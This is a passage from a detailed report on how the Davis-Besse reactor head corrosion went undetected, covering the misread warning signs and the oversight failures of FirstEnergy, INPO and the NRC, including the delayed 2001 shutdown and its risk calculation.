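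The owners' group also relied on inspectors to notice a leak at a refuelling outage long before the six years were up, because it expected a leaking nozzle to produce a large amount of boric acid. That was reasonable if the head was clean, but on a head already covered in boric acid, nobody could see a fresh ring of deposits around one nozzle or tell where additional acid had come from.

### The signs in date order

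Several signs appeared far from the head. The air coolers collected boric acid because moisture condenses on their cold fins and traps airborne dust. Two radiation monitors, which help detect leaks, drew air from the containment through filters that normally lasted a month.

Operators also calculated each day how much water the reactor's cooling system was losing and subtracted what they could account for, such as water draining into a known tank. The remainder is called unidentified leakage. The plant's licence allowed up to 1 gallon a minute of it, but no leakage through the metal of the vessel, its nozzles or the main pipes.

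| When | What staff recorded |
|---|---|
| 1996 outage | White powder on part of the head, and some rust-coloured deposits at a nozzle near the edge |
| 1998 outage | Fist-sized clumps on the head, some white and some red |
| Late 1998 | Unidentified leakage about ten times higher than before |
| November 1998 to May 1999 | Air coolers clogged so often that workers cleaned them 17 times |
| April 1999 | Unidentified leakage of about 0.8 gallons a minute, the highest of the period |
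| May 1999 | Yellow or brown material on the monitor filters, which a laboratory identified as mainly iron oxide |
| After May 1999 | Unidentified leakage of 0.15 to 0.25 gallons a minute, compared with an average of 0.05 in 1996–98 |
| June and July 1999 | Two more cleanings of the air coolers, with a rust colour noted in July |
| May 1999 to April 2001 | Filter changes every one to three weeks |
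| April 2000 outage | Hard, red-brown deposits piled on the head and flowing out of openings at its base |
| June 2000 to May 2001 | Nine more cleanings of the air coolers |
| Autumn 2001 | Unidentified leakage up by another 0.10 to 0.15 gallons a minute, and filter changes every other day by November |

The leakage figures were the least useful of these signs. Measurement error alone could change the daily result by 0.05 to 0.1 gallons a minute, so the figures could not reveal a nozzle that had only begun to leak. FENOC's investigators estimated that even at the end, the cracked nozzles were losing no more than 0.15 to 0.20 gallons a minute. That is 200 to 300 gallons a day, but at most a fifth of the limit. By the time the leak was large enough to show up in this calculation, the steel could already have been badly corroded.

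### Why each sign looked harmless

Boric acid on the head had a known source, the flanges above it. Each flange is a bolted joint with a gasket, connecting a nozzle to the machinery that moves the control rod. These gaskets leaked at all the plants Babcock & Wilcox had designed. In 1991 Davis-Besse found 21 leaking flanges, from which water could drip through the insulation onto the head. The plant had fitted better gaskets to all of them by 1996, but workers had not removed all the old boric acid. When inspectors saw deposits in 1996 and 1998, staff assumed the deposits were left over from the earlier leaks and thought the red colour meant they were old.

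The inspectors also had a poor view. They pushed cameras on poles through small openings around the base of the structure that surrounds the head, and the curve of the steel hid the centre. An engineer estimated in 1996 that they could inspect only 50 to 60 per cent of the surface. Some managers and staff were not worried about the rest, because they believed that nozzles near the centre were unlikely to crack. An industry report from 1992 had given nozzles 1 to 5 the lowest risk of cracking at the plant. Nozzles made from the same batch of metal as those five later had more leaks than nozzles from any other batch in plants of this design.

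The rise in leakage in late 1998 also had an obvious cause. The pressurizer's safety valves were leaking slightly, and the water had been draining into a tank where operators could measure it. In October the company altered the pipes because it feared a sudden discharge might overstress them. Water from the valves then escaped into the containment and counted as unidentified leakage. Staff expected this to raise the leakage figure, and it also seemed to explain the clogged air coolers and filters.

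The company repaired the valves and restored the pipework in May 1999. When the filters kept clogging, staff thought boric acid dust from before the repair was still in the air. In August they installed four large filter units to clear it. These made no notable difference, and the company removed them in October.

In April 2000, staff could again attribute the boric acid to leaking flanges. Inspectors judged that five flanges were leaking, and steam had cut a groove in the one on nozzle 31. The flange on nozzle 3 was a doubtful case because it had boric acid on its underside but none on its vertical faces. Staff recorded it as a probable flange leak, although the acid could also have come up from the head below.

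### Why the explanations failed together

The valves could not explain why the coolers and filters still clogged after May 1999, because they had stopped leaking by then. They were a weak explanation even before that, since the water they leaked came from steam at the top of the pressurizer, which contains much less boric acid than the reactor's water.

Leaking flanges were no better an explanation for the clogged air coolers and the deposits on the reactor head. The flanges had leaked for years in the 1990s without clogging the coolers. The deposits had grown between 1994 and 1998, when the flanges were leaking little or not at all. The company repaired the five suspect flanges in spring 2000, but by June the coolers were clogging again.

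The valves and flanges did not account for the rust. The laboratory ruled out the iron powder that inspectors use to reveal cracks, and concluded that the iron oxide probably came from a component in the containment. The timing of two ventilation fan failures did not fit, since one happened months before the brown filters appeared and the other almost two years afterwards. The particles were also the wrong size to have come from damaged fan blades. An iron or steel part was evidently corroding, and nobody had found it.

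The filters also gave a clue to where the leak was. Fans drew air from around the nozzles and blew it out on one side of the containment, and the monitor that sampled air nearer that exhaust clogged faster than the other one. In 2001 staff moved that monitor's sampling point to the opposite side, and the filters lasted slightly longer.

A leak through the head would have explained the boric acid, the rust and the difference between the monitors. An engineer who inspected the head in 1998 saw marks on some nozzles where droplets had travelled upward, but attributed them to the ventilation.

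This reasoning is much easier in hindsight. One sign was misleading, because the air coolers needed no cleaning after May 2001 even though the leak was probably getting worse. FENOC's investigators guessed that the growing cavity had begun to release larger particles, which settled before they reached the coolers. They also doubted that the signs elsewhere in the containment would have led anyone to the head in time to prevent serious damage. But the NRC's task force thought the company should have found the corrosion by the spring of 2000 at the latest.

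The task force has the better case, because staff could have found the corrosion by cleaning the head and looking at it, without explaining every warning sign. In April 2000 they sprayed it with hot water through the openings, ran short of time, and put it back on the reactor with boric acid still covering the centre.

### The belief that hot deposits are dry

Staff considered it acceptable to leave boric acid on the reactor head because they believed it was dry there. The head runs at about 600 degrees Fahrenheit, so they expected any water that reached it to flash into steam and leave dry crystals, which do little damage to steel. On that assumption, a small flange leak could wait until the next outage, an unfinished cleaning job was safe, and nobody had a pressing reason to look for corrosion under the deposits.

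The belief was partly correct, because dry crystals are fairly harmless and a very small leak does leave the metal dry. The mistake was to assume that every leak onto a hot head would behave like that. A larger leak from below cools the steel and keeps supplying water, while the crust on top hides the wet acid underneath.

The NRC and the rest of the industry shared this belief. NRC's *Information Notice 2002-11* (2002), which told other plants about the cavity less than a week after its discovery, still stated that leaking water would be expected to flash to steam and leave dry crystals. It cautioned that such crystals are not completely harmless and listed wet acid among the possible causes.

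There had been evidence against the belief for 15 years. In March 1987 the Turkey Point plant in Florida found more than 500 pounds of boric acid on a reactor head. A leak had kept the deposits wet, and they had eaten about a quarter of an inch into the steel. That August the Salem plant in New Jersey found nine pits in a reactor head, each about 0.4 inches deep. Neither head was close to failing, which may be why few people at Davis-Besse knew about these cases. But both showed that boric acid on a reactor head could stay wet enough to corrode it.

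A third case from 1987, at Arkansas Nuclear One, was a closer match, although it involved the bottom of a pressurizer. An Alloy 600 tube cracked and leaked about 0.002 gallons a minute, or 3 gallons a day. In less than six months, the leak made a hole three-quarters of an inch deep in the surrounding steel. At that rate, acid would get through a head like Davis-Besse's in under four and a half years. The owners' group made its six-year prediction in 1993, several years after this case.

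Davis-Besse had itself underestimated boric acid before. In early 1992 staff found a leak at a joint in a vent pipe that runs from the head to a steam generator. They expected little corrosion and ran the plant for another year before repairing the leak. An NRC inspector later recalled that more than an inch of steel had corroded away. The leak had also clogged the air coolers and the monitor filters, and the clogging stopped after the repair. When both signs returned in 1998, the plant therefore had an example from its own history of what they could mean.

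The second warning came in 1998 from a valve that controls the spray of water into the pressurizer. Staff found it leaking and corroded during that year's outage. It leaked again when the plant restarted, and they judged the leak acceptable. By October boric acid had attacked the nuts holding the valve together. One was 30 per cent dissolved, another 93 per cent, and a third completely. The nuts were made of the wrong material, so the company could treat the event partly as a mix-up over parts. It also trained some of its staff on boric acid, including several who inspected and cleaned the head in 2000.

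In May 2001 a Davis-Besse engineer described the valve's corrosion at an industry workshop. The lessons on the slides included the failure to recognise that red-brown deposits meant a serious loss of metal. The last slide read "May your boric acid always be white!" By then, the plant's filters had been turning brown for two years.

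## Why the company's reviewers and INPO missed the corrosion

Others besides the engineers who inspected the reactor vessel head could have caught the corrosion. The company had quality assurance auditors, an independent safety engineering group and a review board. The owners' group for Babcock & Wilcox reactors had told the NRC that its members would look for leaks, and INPO sent evaluation teams to the plant. Several of these reviewers knew that Davis-Besse had leaks, but there is no record that any of them looked at the head or the videotapes of it.

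### The company's own reviewers

The quality assurance auditors reviewed the spring 2000 refuelling outage, when workers put the head back with boric acid still on it. In their report they listed "aggressive cleaning" of the head among the plant's good points and credited the engineers with "noteworthy persistence". They later told the NRC task force that they had relied on a condition report, the plant's form for recording a problem and what staff did about it. They had not seen the head, the cleaning or the videotapes.

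According to the condition report, staff had noticed no damage when they inspected the head after cleaning it, but the task force found no evidence that anyone had inspected the centre. The auditors would have seen their mistake if they had watched the inspection tapes, which they could have done in an office, away from the radiation. On the tape made before the cleaning, inspectors talk of "mountains" of boric acid, and their camera gets stuck in it at one point. The tape made afterwards shows deposits still filling the gap between the head and its insulation in some places.

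The auditors could also have talked to the engineer leading the work. The company took the cleaning equipment away after one day without consulting that engineer, and moved the head back to the reactor the same day to stay on schedule. Task force members wrote in working notes, released as NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force Meeting* (2002), that the engineer responsible for the reactor's cooling system was upset that the head would not be completely clean. Someone apparently also raised the matter with the plant's ombudsman, whose job was to handle employees' safety concerns. The ombudsman does not seem to have treated it as a safety concern, and the task force found no record of it in the files.

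The independent safety engineering group, which the company set up after a loss of feedwater in 1985, had come closer to finding the problem. In August 1999 its engineers reviewed the plant's response to the previous year's leakage. They judged it appropriate overall, but found that nobody took proper responsibility for the procedure on leaks, and they disagreed with how staff had classified this one. Nothing seems to have improved as a result, since the plant searched less thoroughly for leaks in 2000 than in 1999. In 2000 the company also dissolved the group and gave its work to quality assurance, whose auditors praised the search. Keeping the group might have changed nothing, since it had not found the leak either, but its engineers had at least criticised how the plant handled leaks.

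The review board was meant to give senior managers an independent opinion. According to the timeline in FENOC's *Management and Human Performance Root Causes* (2002), staff told the board in July 1999 that the radiation monitor filters would soon clog more slowly, because the iron powder they blamed was disappearing from the air. The laboratory later ruled out iron powder as the cause, and the filters kept clogging. The board could have noticed this without knowing anything about corrosion, by writing down the forecast and asking at its next meeting whether it had come true. In 2001 the board concluded that an active leak was clogging the air coolers, which the staff already knew.

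Lew Myers, FENOC's chief operating officer, later called the board one of the things that had failed. He said its members had considered a possible leak from the head, and their decisions were probably reasonable given the data they had. The board met about once a quarter, for a couple of days. The auditors did not report to the engineers whose work they were judging but, like the board, they got most of their facts from those engineers.

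### The owners' group's promise

In 1993 the owners' group had argued that cracked nozzles were not an urgent danger, because inspectors would find a leak long before it weakened the head. This argument depended on the quality of the inspections. According to Myers, the group had told the NRC that its members would inspect the head at every outage, look for as little as one cubic inch of boric acid, and find its source before restarting. Davis-Besse had no procedure that required this.

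The owners' group never checked whether utilities acted on its reports. Its former chairman told the NRC task force that each utility's representative was expected to see that the utility did its part. Davis-Besse's representative on the materials committee said that the reports went to members for information, with no means of making sure that anyone acted on them. Each evidently thought that somebody else was responsible for checking. One of the plant's engineers had never read the 1993 report. Another, who had been responsible for evaluating boric acid corrosion, did not remember that it discussed corrosion of the head.

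The plant had a system for tracking its commitments, but the entry for this one tracked only whether the owners' group replied to the NRC. Staff closed the entry with a note that they would do proper inspections in 1994. In March 1994 an engineer objected that they might have closed it too soon. Two months later the plant dismissed the objection, reasoning that its existing inspections were acceptable and that the NRC had only recommended better ones.

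In April 1995 the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body, published a guidebook on boric acid corrosion. It explained that a loss of performance in air coolers can be a sign of a leak too small to measure directly, and it also mentioned high readings of airborne particles. Davis-Besse had both symptoms within four years, but it had not added this guidance to its boric acid programme.

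Myers told the NRC's advisory committee that neither INPO nor the NRC had criticized the plant for the missing procedure. He had an interest in spreading the blame, since writing the procedure was his company's job. But he was right that an outsider could have found the gap without going near the reactor, by reading the owners' group's report and asking for the procedure that put it into practice.

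### What INPO knew

INPO doesn't publish the dates or findings of its evaluations. It was evaluating each American plant about every two years at the time, so it probably evaluated Davis-Besse about three times between 1996 and 2001. Outsiders know a little about these visits from the task force's working notes and from a public workshop on safety culture in June 2003.

The NRC task force's draft notes, in which it marked some facts for further checking, contain three short entries on INPO. Davis-Besse's INPO rating had dropped from 1, the best, to 2 "within the last few years". INPO had noted chronic leaks from the reactor's cooling system but not the boric acid on the head. It had also approved of the plant's use of a power washer on the air coolers, because this kept down the workers' radiation dose. In its published report, the task force wrote only that some "third-party reviews" had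 noted the long history of leaks and the corroded pressurizer valve without connecting these signs. Those reviews probably included INPO's evaluations.

The praise for the power washer was partly justified, since cleaning the coolers exposed workers to a lot of radiation. But boric acid kept building up on the coolers, which meant the plant had a leak somewhere. INPO's reviewers saw that the staff cleaned the coolers well, but either did not ask why they had to do it so often or accepted the answer.

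David Collins, an engineering analyst at the Millstone plant in Connecticut, gave a fuller account at the workshop. On a slide reproduced in the NRC's *Proceedings of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Safety Culture Workshop* (2003), he wrote that INPO had known of weaknesses in Davis-Besse's boric acid programme and of a general decline at the plant. He added that the plant's staff had pushed back considerably against INPO's evaluations. Collins did not work for INPO and gave no source, so his account is weaker evidence than a statement from INPO.

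George Felgate, who ran INPO's analysis division, told the same meeting that INPO had noticed several of the weaknesses that investigators later blamed for the damage. The plant made poor use of operating experience, its engineers were not rigorous enough, and its supervisors may have spent too little time watching and coaching their staff. INPO had picked up "probably more than half" of the organisational causes, according to the NRC transcript. But it never considered them together, and it did not warn FirstEnergy's leaders that the combination was a reason to worry.

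INPO had seen at least one of these weaknesses as early as January 1993, when its findings included radiation technicians who did not know the lessons of other plants. It also had a standard to apply. Its performance objectives had included a section on safety culture since at least 1997, as a member of the advisory committee pointed out to Felgate.

A score of 2 was also unlikely to alarm anyone. Peach Bottom had received a 5 and still resisted for two years. FirstEnergy's executives also had figures that made the plant look excellent. Collins quoted the company's chief executive as saying that Davis-Besse had run at 99.7 per cent of capacity in 2001, had completed a 500-day run, and had gone 5.5 million working hours without an accident that made anyone miss a day's work. The chief executive asked whether that would have warned anybody else of a problem.

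Felgate's "more than half" relies on hindsight, because INPO was comparing its old findings with a list of causes that investigators drew up after the event. At the time, those findings were mixed with others that turned out not to matter, and every plant receives some findings. One committee member asked how many symptoms INPO needed to see before it judged a plant's safety culture inadequate. Another asked whether INPO would now raise concerns sooner and accept more false alarms. Felgate described better data analysis and more attention to how plants were organised, but gave no threshold. Collins thought that Davis-Besse's culture was probably no worse than that of many other plants. If so, a test strict enough to catch Davis-Besse would have caught many of them too, and INPO would have had to persuade a large part of its membership that something was wrong.

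A stronger warning might not have saved the head. Philadelphia Electric took years to respond to INPO's warnings, and by the late 1990s acid was corroding the steel at Davis-Besse at a rate of inches a year. The warning would have had to lead managers to clean the head properly in April 2000. A reviewer could have prompted that cleaning more directly by asking to see the tape of the head.

Because the evaluations are confidential, several things remain unknown:

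- Did INPO's teams ask where the leaks were coming from, and what did the staff tell them?
- Did INPO have observers at the plant during the 2000 outage?
- What did the teams say to FirstEnergy's executives at the exit meetings?
- Why did the rating fall, and in which year?

It would help anyone who runs a review to know whether the teams never asked about the leaks or asked and accepted a wrong explanation, because the first problem calls for better questions and the second for checking the answers. INPO drew up 14 recommendations for itself after the event, but Felgate described only some of the resulting changes.

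### Pressures that a visiting team could have seen

FENOC's own investigators interviewed more than 120 people and went through about 700 documents. Their main conclusion, which FENOC presented in August 2002, was that from the mid-1990s managers had concentrated on production and thought doing the minimum the regulations required was safe enough. Staff assumed a problem was not serious unless someone proved it was. The investigators looked at 22 condition reports and found that staff had ranked them too low to require a search for the underlying cause. They also found little sign of quality assurance at work, and they found that senior managers' bonuses rewarded production more than safety.

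The company said that staff had expected nozzles to crack eventually, but at older plants first. The NRC replied that the company had behaved as though cracking "can't happen" and called this "complete denial", Nuclear Engineering International reported.

Between 1991 and 2001 the plant cut its engineering staff from 218 to 123, and its engineering budget fell by almost 60 per cent after inflation. Of the 21 engineers in charge of plant systems, 11 had done that work for less than three years. The engineer who coordinated the boric acid programme also looked after some of the emergency pumps and several other systems. Engineers told the NRC task force that people did not always report problems, because whoever reported a problem often had to solve it on top of their other work.

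The clearest example of delay was a plan to cut larger openings in the structure around the head so that workers could see and clean the whole head. Staff first proposed this in March 1990. The company cancelled the plan in 1992, saying that cameras and the existing cleaning methods were good enough. Staff proposed it again in May 1994, and managers put it off at least 11 times, mainly because of the cost. They argued that safety did not require the openings and that not every sister plant had them. According to the task force's notes, Davis-Besse and Arkansas Nuclear One were the two plants that were late in making the change.

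| What was happening | Where a reviewer could have found it | Would a visiting team have noticed? |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering staff fell by 44 per cent in ten years | Staffing records and interviews | Yes, by comparing several years |
| Managers kept deferring the openings | List of planned modifications | Yes, especially a reviewer from a sister plant |
| Senior bonuses favoured production | Company pay policy | Yes, in a review of headquarters |
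| Staff ranked condition reports too low | The reports themselves | Yes, by reading a sample on one subject |
| Workers stopped cleaning the head early | Videotapes and the engineer leading the work | Only if the team asked |
| Acid was dissolving the steel | Under the deposits | No, until someone removed them |

A visiting team could have seen most of the evidence but would have had to work out what it meant. Many utilities were cutting costs in the 1990s, and INPO had devoted its 1996 conference for chief executives to keeping attention on safety as electricity markets opened to competition. A reviewer could have seen the staff cuts and thought them normal. The postponed openings were a better clue, because they directly affected an inspection that staff needed to do and other plants had already made the change. A team could quickly ask each plant which safety-related work it has postponed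 most often.

Myers gave the workshop other examples. Engineers at FENOC's two other plants wrote an "operability determination" when they had to decide whether faulty equipment could stay in service. Davis-Besse called the same document an "operability justification", a name that implied the equipment could stay in service. Managers elsewhere in the company went through every condition report each morning, but those at Davis-Besse did not. FENOC's chief operating officer at the time went into the containment once during the last refuelling outage, and most of the plant's managers did not go in at all. When surveys found a "clay layer" between managers and employees, the company responded by ending the surveys. People from the company's other plants could have noticed all of this after working at Davis-Besse for a few days.

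After the shutdown, FENOC hired consultants to assess the plant's safety culture. A team of four surveyed the staff over three days in February 2003, then spent about a week and a half watching staff at work and interviewing 88 people, whom they also asked to rate the organisation on set scales. Performance, Safety, and Health Associates' *Safety Culture Evaluation of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2003) concluded that managers and staff did not share the same values, that some people were still reluctant to take responsibility for problems, and that the plant did not learn systematically from its own experience or anyone else's.

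INPO's teams had about as much time on site as the consultants, so time alone does not explain why INPO gave no such warning. But the consultants knew the plant had nearly had a serious accident, and they were there to look for this kind of weakness. Finding it at a plant that had just run for 500 days would have been much harder.

Members of the advisory committee disagreed about how much safety culture explained. George Apostolakis, who chaired the workshop, wondered whether the staff's real failing was in engineering, because they had found one explanation for each sign and had not considered others that fitted just as well. John Sieber thought there were two separate problems. The first was a technical mistake, since nobody had expected leaking acid to make such a large hole in a reactor head. The second was that the staff had not questioned why the filters needed changing all the time,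 which took no special knowledge.

Sieber's division helps in planning a review. A general team can ask about the filters, but it takes a corrosion specialist to question the belief that hot deposits stay dry. INPO worked on both. It began its specialist visits on cooling-system leaks in 2003, but at the workshop Felgate talked mainly about culture.

### Report 02-4 and INPO's work on safety culture

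In November 2002 INPO issued Significant Operating Experience Report 02-4. It was the first since 1997 that INPO had marked red, which meant that members had to act urgently. It contained three recommendations:

1. Every utility should discuss the Davis-Besse case with all its managers, down to first-line supervisors, and consider how the same causes applied to its own plants.
2. Every utility should assess its own safety culture and send INPO the results.
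3. Every plant should list abnormal conditions that had gone unexplained for a long time, and find out why they occurred.

The third recommendation deals most directly with what went wrong. Felgate gave the example of a crew with one pump that runs smoothly and another that shakes the pipes, who say that this is just how the plant runs. At Davis-Besse the list would have included the filters and the air coolers. But staff would have had to admit that they could not explain what was happening to them, and for most of the period they thought they could.

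The second recommendation has a weakness that Thomas Murley, a former senior NRC official, had raised earlier in the day: a plant with a poor safety culture may give itself good marks. Felgate answered that, as far as he knew, teams from several utilities were carrying out the assessments, and that INPO would send back any that were not good enough. He had seen about ten and found them "quite candid". Graham Leitch, a committee member, worried that INPO would mark the recommendations as done at its next visit and that the industry would forget them within five years. Felgate said that INPO kept following up on its most important reports and that this would be one of them.

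INPO also looked for figures that could give an earlier warning. Its analysts found a strong correlation between the number of "significant and noteworthy" events at a plant and a history of long shutdowns or of events important to safety. They began contacting plants that seemed to be running well but showed the same trend. Felgate did not say how often the measure gave a false alarm, or whether it would have singled out Davis-Besse. The measure could also miss plants whose staff explain problems away, because they may report fewer events.

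Another committee member, Dana Powers, was the hardest to convince. He asked whether INPO might now combine its observations so thoroughly that it would miss the specific fault behind the next event. He also asked why anyone should trust INPO to fix the problem when it had failed as badly as the company and the NRC. Felgate agreed that INPO would have to prove itself, and he invited the NRC to monitor its work on safety culture. Leitch suggested going further and requiring plant managers to defend their safety culture before a panel like the one that accredits training. Felgate doubted that such an elaborate process was necessary.

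INPO published its principles for a strong nuclear safety culture in 2004, including a questioning attitude and the constant examination of safety. INPO's teams now talk with the chief executive about early signs of decline, which gives them a regular chance to deliver the kind of warning that FirstEnergy never received.

These are changes in what INPO tells its teams to do. It is harder to tell whether the teams now find more. INPO could check by comparing its evaluations from before and after 2002. It could count how often teams warned a chief executive about safety culture, how many of those plants later got into trouble, and how many plants got into trouble without a warning. Only INPO has the reports needed to do this, and nothing Felgate presented in 2003 answered Powers's question.

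## Why the Nuclear Regulatory Commission missed it and delayed the shutdown

Unlike INPO, the NRC had resident inspectors at Davis-Besse all year and the power to close the reactor. The inspectors knew about most of the warning signs but did not realise what they meant. In autumn 2001 NRC headquarters, worried about another danger posed by the same nozzles, drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of the year, but then let it run for 47 days past that deadline.

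### What the inspectors at the plant knew

At the start of the refuelling outage in spring 2000, the senior resident inspector learned that there was boric acid on the reactor head. He did not tell his supervisor or look into it. He later told the NRC task force that he remembered white crystals and nothing to suggest a large quantity. The company had written two condition reports about the boric acid, and he was not sure which he had read. One described red-brown deposits up to an inch and a half thick, estimated that 15 gallons had come out through the openings at the base, and had photographs attached.

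According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a company official remembered showing the photographs to one of the two resident inspectors. The inspector did not recall seeing them but saw no reason to doubt the official. He said he would not have thought the rust significant at the time. Both inspectors assumed the company would clean the head before restarting the reactor.

The senior inspector had some reason to trust the company. A year earlier he had investigated the corroded pressurizer valve and thought well of the company's plans to improve its boric acid programme. The NRC cited the company for a violation in August 1999, and its procedures then called for an inspection to check whether the company had carried out those plans, but nobody did one. Some regional managers thought the first investigation was enough, and some saw the case as a mix-up over the valve's nuts, as the company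 could too. An inspector who checked would have found that the promised training lasted one hour and missed some of the people who dealt with boric acid.

In April 2000 another NRC inspector, a visiting specialist, watched tests on a weld at the edge of the head the same week the company filmed the deposits. The specialist also read a condition report about boric acid hiding the head's bolts, judged the company's response appropriate, and later remembered nothing unusual.

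NRC inspectors discussed the leak in five consecutive reports between February and September 1999. In the last one they noted that nobody had found the source of the rust and that the company planned a thorough search at the next outage. The NRC did not check whether that search took place, and the company seems to have done only its routine inspections.

NRC staff then left out much of this information when they summarized it. The NRC kept a list of issues at each plant for its performance reviews, and the list for Davis-Besse did not mention the iron oxide. Staff copied two items onto it from those five reports. Both were praise for the company, one for shutting down early to fix its valves and the other for trying hard to find out what was clogging the filters.

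The NRC had one more routine chance to notice the problem, through its periodic inspections of each plant's corrective action programme, which staff use to report and fix problems. It inspected the programme at Davis-Besse in August 1998, before most of the signs had appeared, and not again until February 2001. The second team chose what to examine from a list of shortened descriptions of condition reports. The entry for the report with the photographs mentioned only that boric acid had leaked from the openings at the base of the head. The team did not choose it, and no NRC manager suggested the leak as a subject. A team cannot read the thousands of condition reports that a plant produces each year, but this one could have asked for all those on one recurring problem.

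### A good performer gets less attention

The supervisor responsible for the plant in the NRC's regional office recorded the clogged coolers and filters in a logbook for about three years. He said he normally raised such matters at the office's daily meeting, but most of his senior managers did not remember hearing about them.

The NRC's regional office was dealing with more obvious problems at other plants. Three others in the region were in long shutdowns during those years, and for a time the supervisor responsible for Davis-Besse also oversaw one of them. Davis-Besse had only one resident inspector for about a year from November 1998, when the coolers and filters were clogging most often. The NRC spent 1,422 hours inspecting the plant in 1999, compared with an average of 2,558 at the region's single-reactor sites.

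Sending inspectors to the worst plants is sensible, but it makes problems harder to find at a plant wrongly thought to be good. The NRC thought Davis-Besse was a good performer, so it inspected the plant less and had less chance of discovering its mistake. Complaints from workers did not correct the impression either. The NRC received 10 from Davis-Besse between 1997 and 2001, compared with an average of 31 per plant, but a low number can mean either that staff are content or that they keep quiet.

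From April 2000 the NRC graded plants partly by numerical indicators. The leakage indicator stayed green, the best colour, up to 0.5 gallons a minute, half the legal limit. Unidentified leakage at Davis-Besse had reached 0.8 gallons a minute in 1999, which would have triggered an extra inspection if the indicator had existed. By the time it did, leakage had fallen to between 0.1 and 0.3 gallons a minute. One of FirstEnergy's later analyses put the leak at nozzle 3 at 0.025 gallons a minute, a twentieth of the threshold. Davis-Besse received only green grades until the company found the cavity.

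The new system also discouraged inspectors from writing about the leak. It kept minor matters out of their reports, and they regarded leakage below the limit as minor. But the licence allowed no leakage through the vessel or its nozzles, and the daily measurement did not show whether a leak came from there or from a valve, where a drip could reasonably be treated as minor.

None of the inspectors the task force interviewed had received training on boric acid corrosion or nozzle cracking. The NRC had a procedure for inspecting plants' boric acid programmes, but it was optional, and inspectors used it at only 15 reactors in ten years. The NRC cancelled the procedure for lack of use on 17 September 2001, a month after asking plants to look for cracked nozzles.

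Other people in the agency knew more. A December 1994 memo from headquarters concluded that water from a cracked nozzle could corrode the head. But it relied on analyses that estimated the damage would take at least six to nine years to become dangerous, so the NRC did not treat the matter as urgent. In 1993 the agency had accepted the owners' group's similar argument without checking whether plants inspected their heads well enough to find a leak.

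After France found its first cracked nozzle at its Bugey plant in 1991, its regulator required extensive testing of the nozzles, with the insulation removed, at every refuelling. French operators found it cheaper to replace the heads than to keep testing them. The NRC knew about the French cracks, but many of its staff had not heard of them or thought they did not apply to American plants.

### From the Oconee cracks to a drafted order

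Until 2001 the most common cracks ran lengthwise along the nozzle. These worried the NRC least because they could let water out but were unlikely to break the nozzle. In spring 2001 the operator of the Oconee plant found large cracks running around its nozzles. If one of these grew far enough, the pressure inside the vessel could shoot the nozzle out of the head and leave a hole a few inches wide. The NRC and FirstEnergy spent that autumn arguing about the risk of such an accident, and neither was thinking about corrosion.

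In August 2001 the NRC issued a bulletin to the operators of pressurized water reactors. It asked those whose reactor vessel heads were most vulnerable to inspect the nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. A bulletin requires a company to respond, but not to inspect. According to GAO, the operators of all the highly vulnerable reactors planned to meet the deadline, except those of Davis-Besse and one reactor at the D.C. Cook plant in Michigan.

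In September FirstEnergy proposed to inspect in April 2002, after a refuelling shutdown already planned for 31 March. The NRC had no guidance on when to close a plant that might be dangerous, so its staff used their guidance on licence changes, which lists five principles: the plant should comply with the rules, keep its layers of protection, keep its safety margins, add little risk, and monitor the result. In mid-September the staff thought Davis-Besse met only the first of these.

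NRC officials had strong but indirect evidence that the plant was leaking. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked and leaking nozzles. A FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably did too, and one company estimate put the number of leaking nozzles at almost nine. Any such leak would break the terms of the licence. But the officials believed they needed direct proof to order a shutdown on those grounds, and nobody could get it without shutting the plant down. They instead drafted the order on the ground that the plant might be in a hazardous condition. The NRC later told GAO that there had been no legal objection to the draft.

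The deadline was also hard to defend. Brian Sheron, the NRC official who led the decision, later told GAO's consultants that the date of 31 December could just as easily have been the end of February or March. FirstEnergy could therefore ask why a few more weeks mattered. In practice, the NRC now had to show that the plant was dangerous, whereas in the bulletin it had asked the company to show that the plant was safe.

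At the end of November the NRC told FirstEnergy that the order had gone to the commissioners, and asked whether the company could do anything to make it unnecessary. The next day FirstEnergy offered to shut down by 16 February 2002. Until then it would lower the reactor's operating temperature from 605 to 598 degrees Fahrenheit and name an operator to start the emergency cooling if a nozzle broke off. One NRC official dismissed the measures as "window dressing", because such a small change in temperature would hardly slow a crack in seven weeks. The NRC staff thought a dedicated operator would reduce the risk considerably, but they learned after accepting the offer that this person would also have other duties.

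On 28 November Sheron asked a meeting of technical staff and managers whether they could accept the new date. Three of them objected. He then asked whether anyone thought the plant would be unsafe to run until 16 February, and nobody did. The second question made it much harder to object, because a lack of evidence that the plant was safe was reason enough to reject the date, but calling the plant unsafe required evidence that nobody had. The NRC accepted FirstEnergy's offer within days. It kept no record of the meeting and did not send the company its reasons until December 2002.

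The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency delayed the shutdown in large part to spare FirstEnergy the cost of shutting down early. The NRC denied this, and GAO found nothing in the agency's files that showed who was right.

The NRC also points out that it depended on FirstEnergy for accurate information, as federal rules entitle it to do. The company's answers about the condition of the head did not match its own records, and the task force thought that accurate answers might have led the NRC to the corrosion a few months sooner. But headquarters could have asked the resident inspectors, who had access to those records. Jack Strosnider, an NRC manager involved in the decision, did not believe anyone had contacted them. He told the consultants that a resident inspector could rarely help much with such a question, but in this case an inspector could have helped a great deal by sending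 headquarters the photographs.

### The risk estimate

NRC staff estimated how much the delay would add to the risk of damage to the reactor's fuel. GAO asked three engineering professors to examine the calculation. One of them, Thomas Pigford, had served on the Kemeny Commission. The main steps were as follows:

| Step | Estimate | As odds |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year that a cracked nozzle breaks off | 0.02 | 1 in 50 |
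| Chance that this leads to core damage | 0.0027 | 1 in 370 |
| Added risk of core damage per year (0.02 × 0.0027) | 0.000054 | 1 in 18,500 |
| Share of a year from 31 December to 16 February (47 ÷ 365) | 0.129 | |
| Added risk over the 47 days (0.000054 × 0.129) | 0.000007 | 1 in 144,000 |

The NRC rounded the last figure down to 0.000005, or 1 in 200,000.

Under its guideline for licence changes, the NRC generally refuses a change that adds 1 in 100,000 or more to the yearly risk of core damage. The yearly figure for the cracked nozzles at Davis-Besse was more than five times that, and about as large as the plant's risk from all other causes combined.

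The NRC replied to GAO that the yearly figure was only an intermediate step, because nobody had proposed to run the plant for a year. If the added risk lasts for 47 days and is zero for the rest of the year, the average for the year is about 0.000005, half the limit. The NRC argued that without this adjustment, seven weeks of operation would be rated as risky as twelve months.

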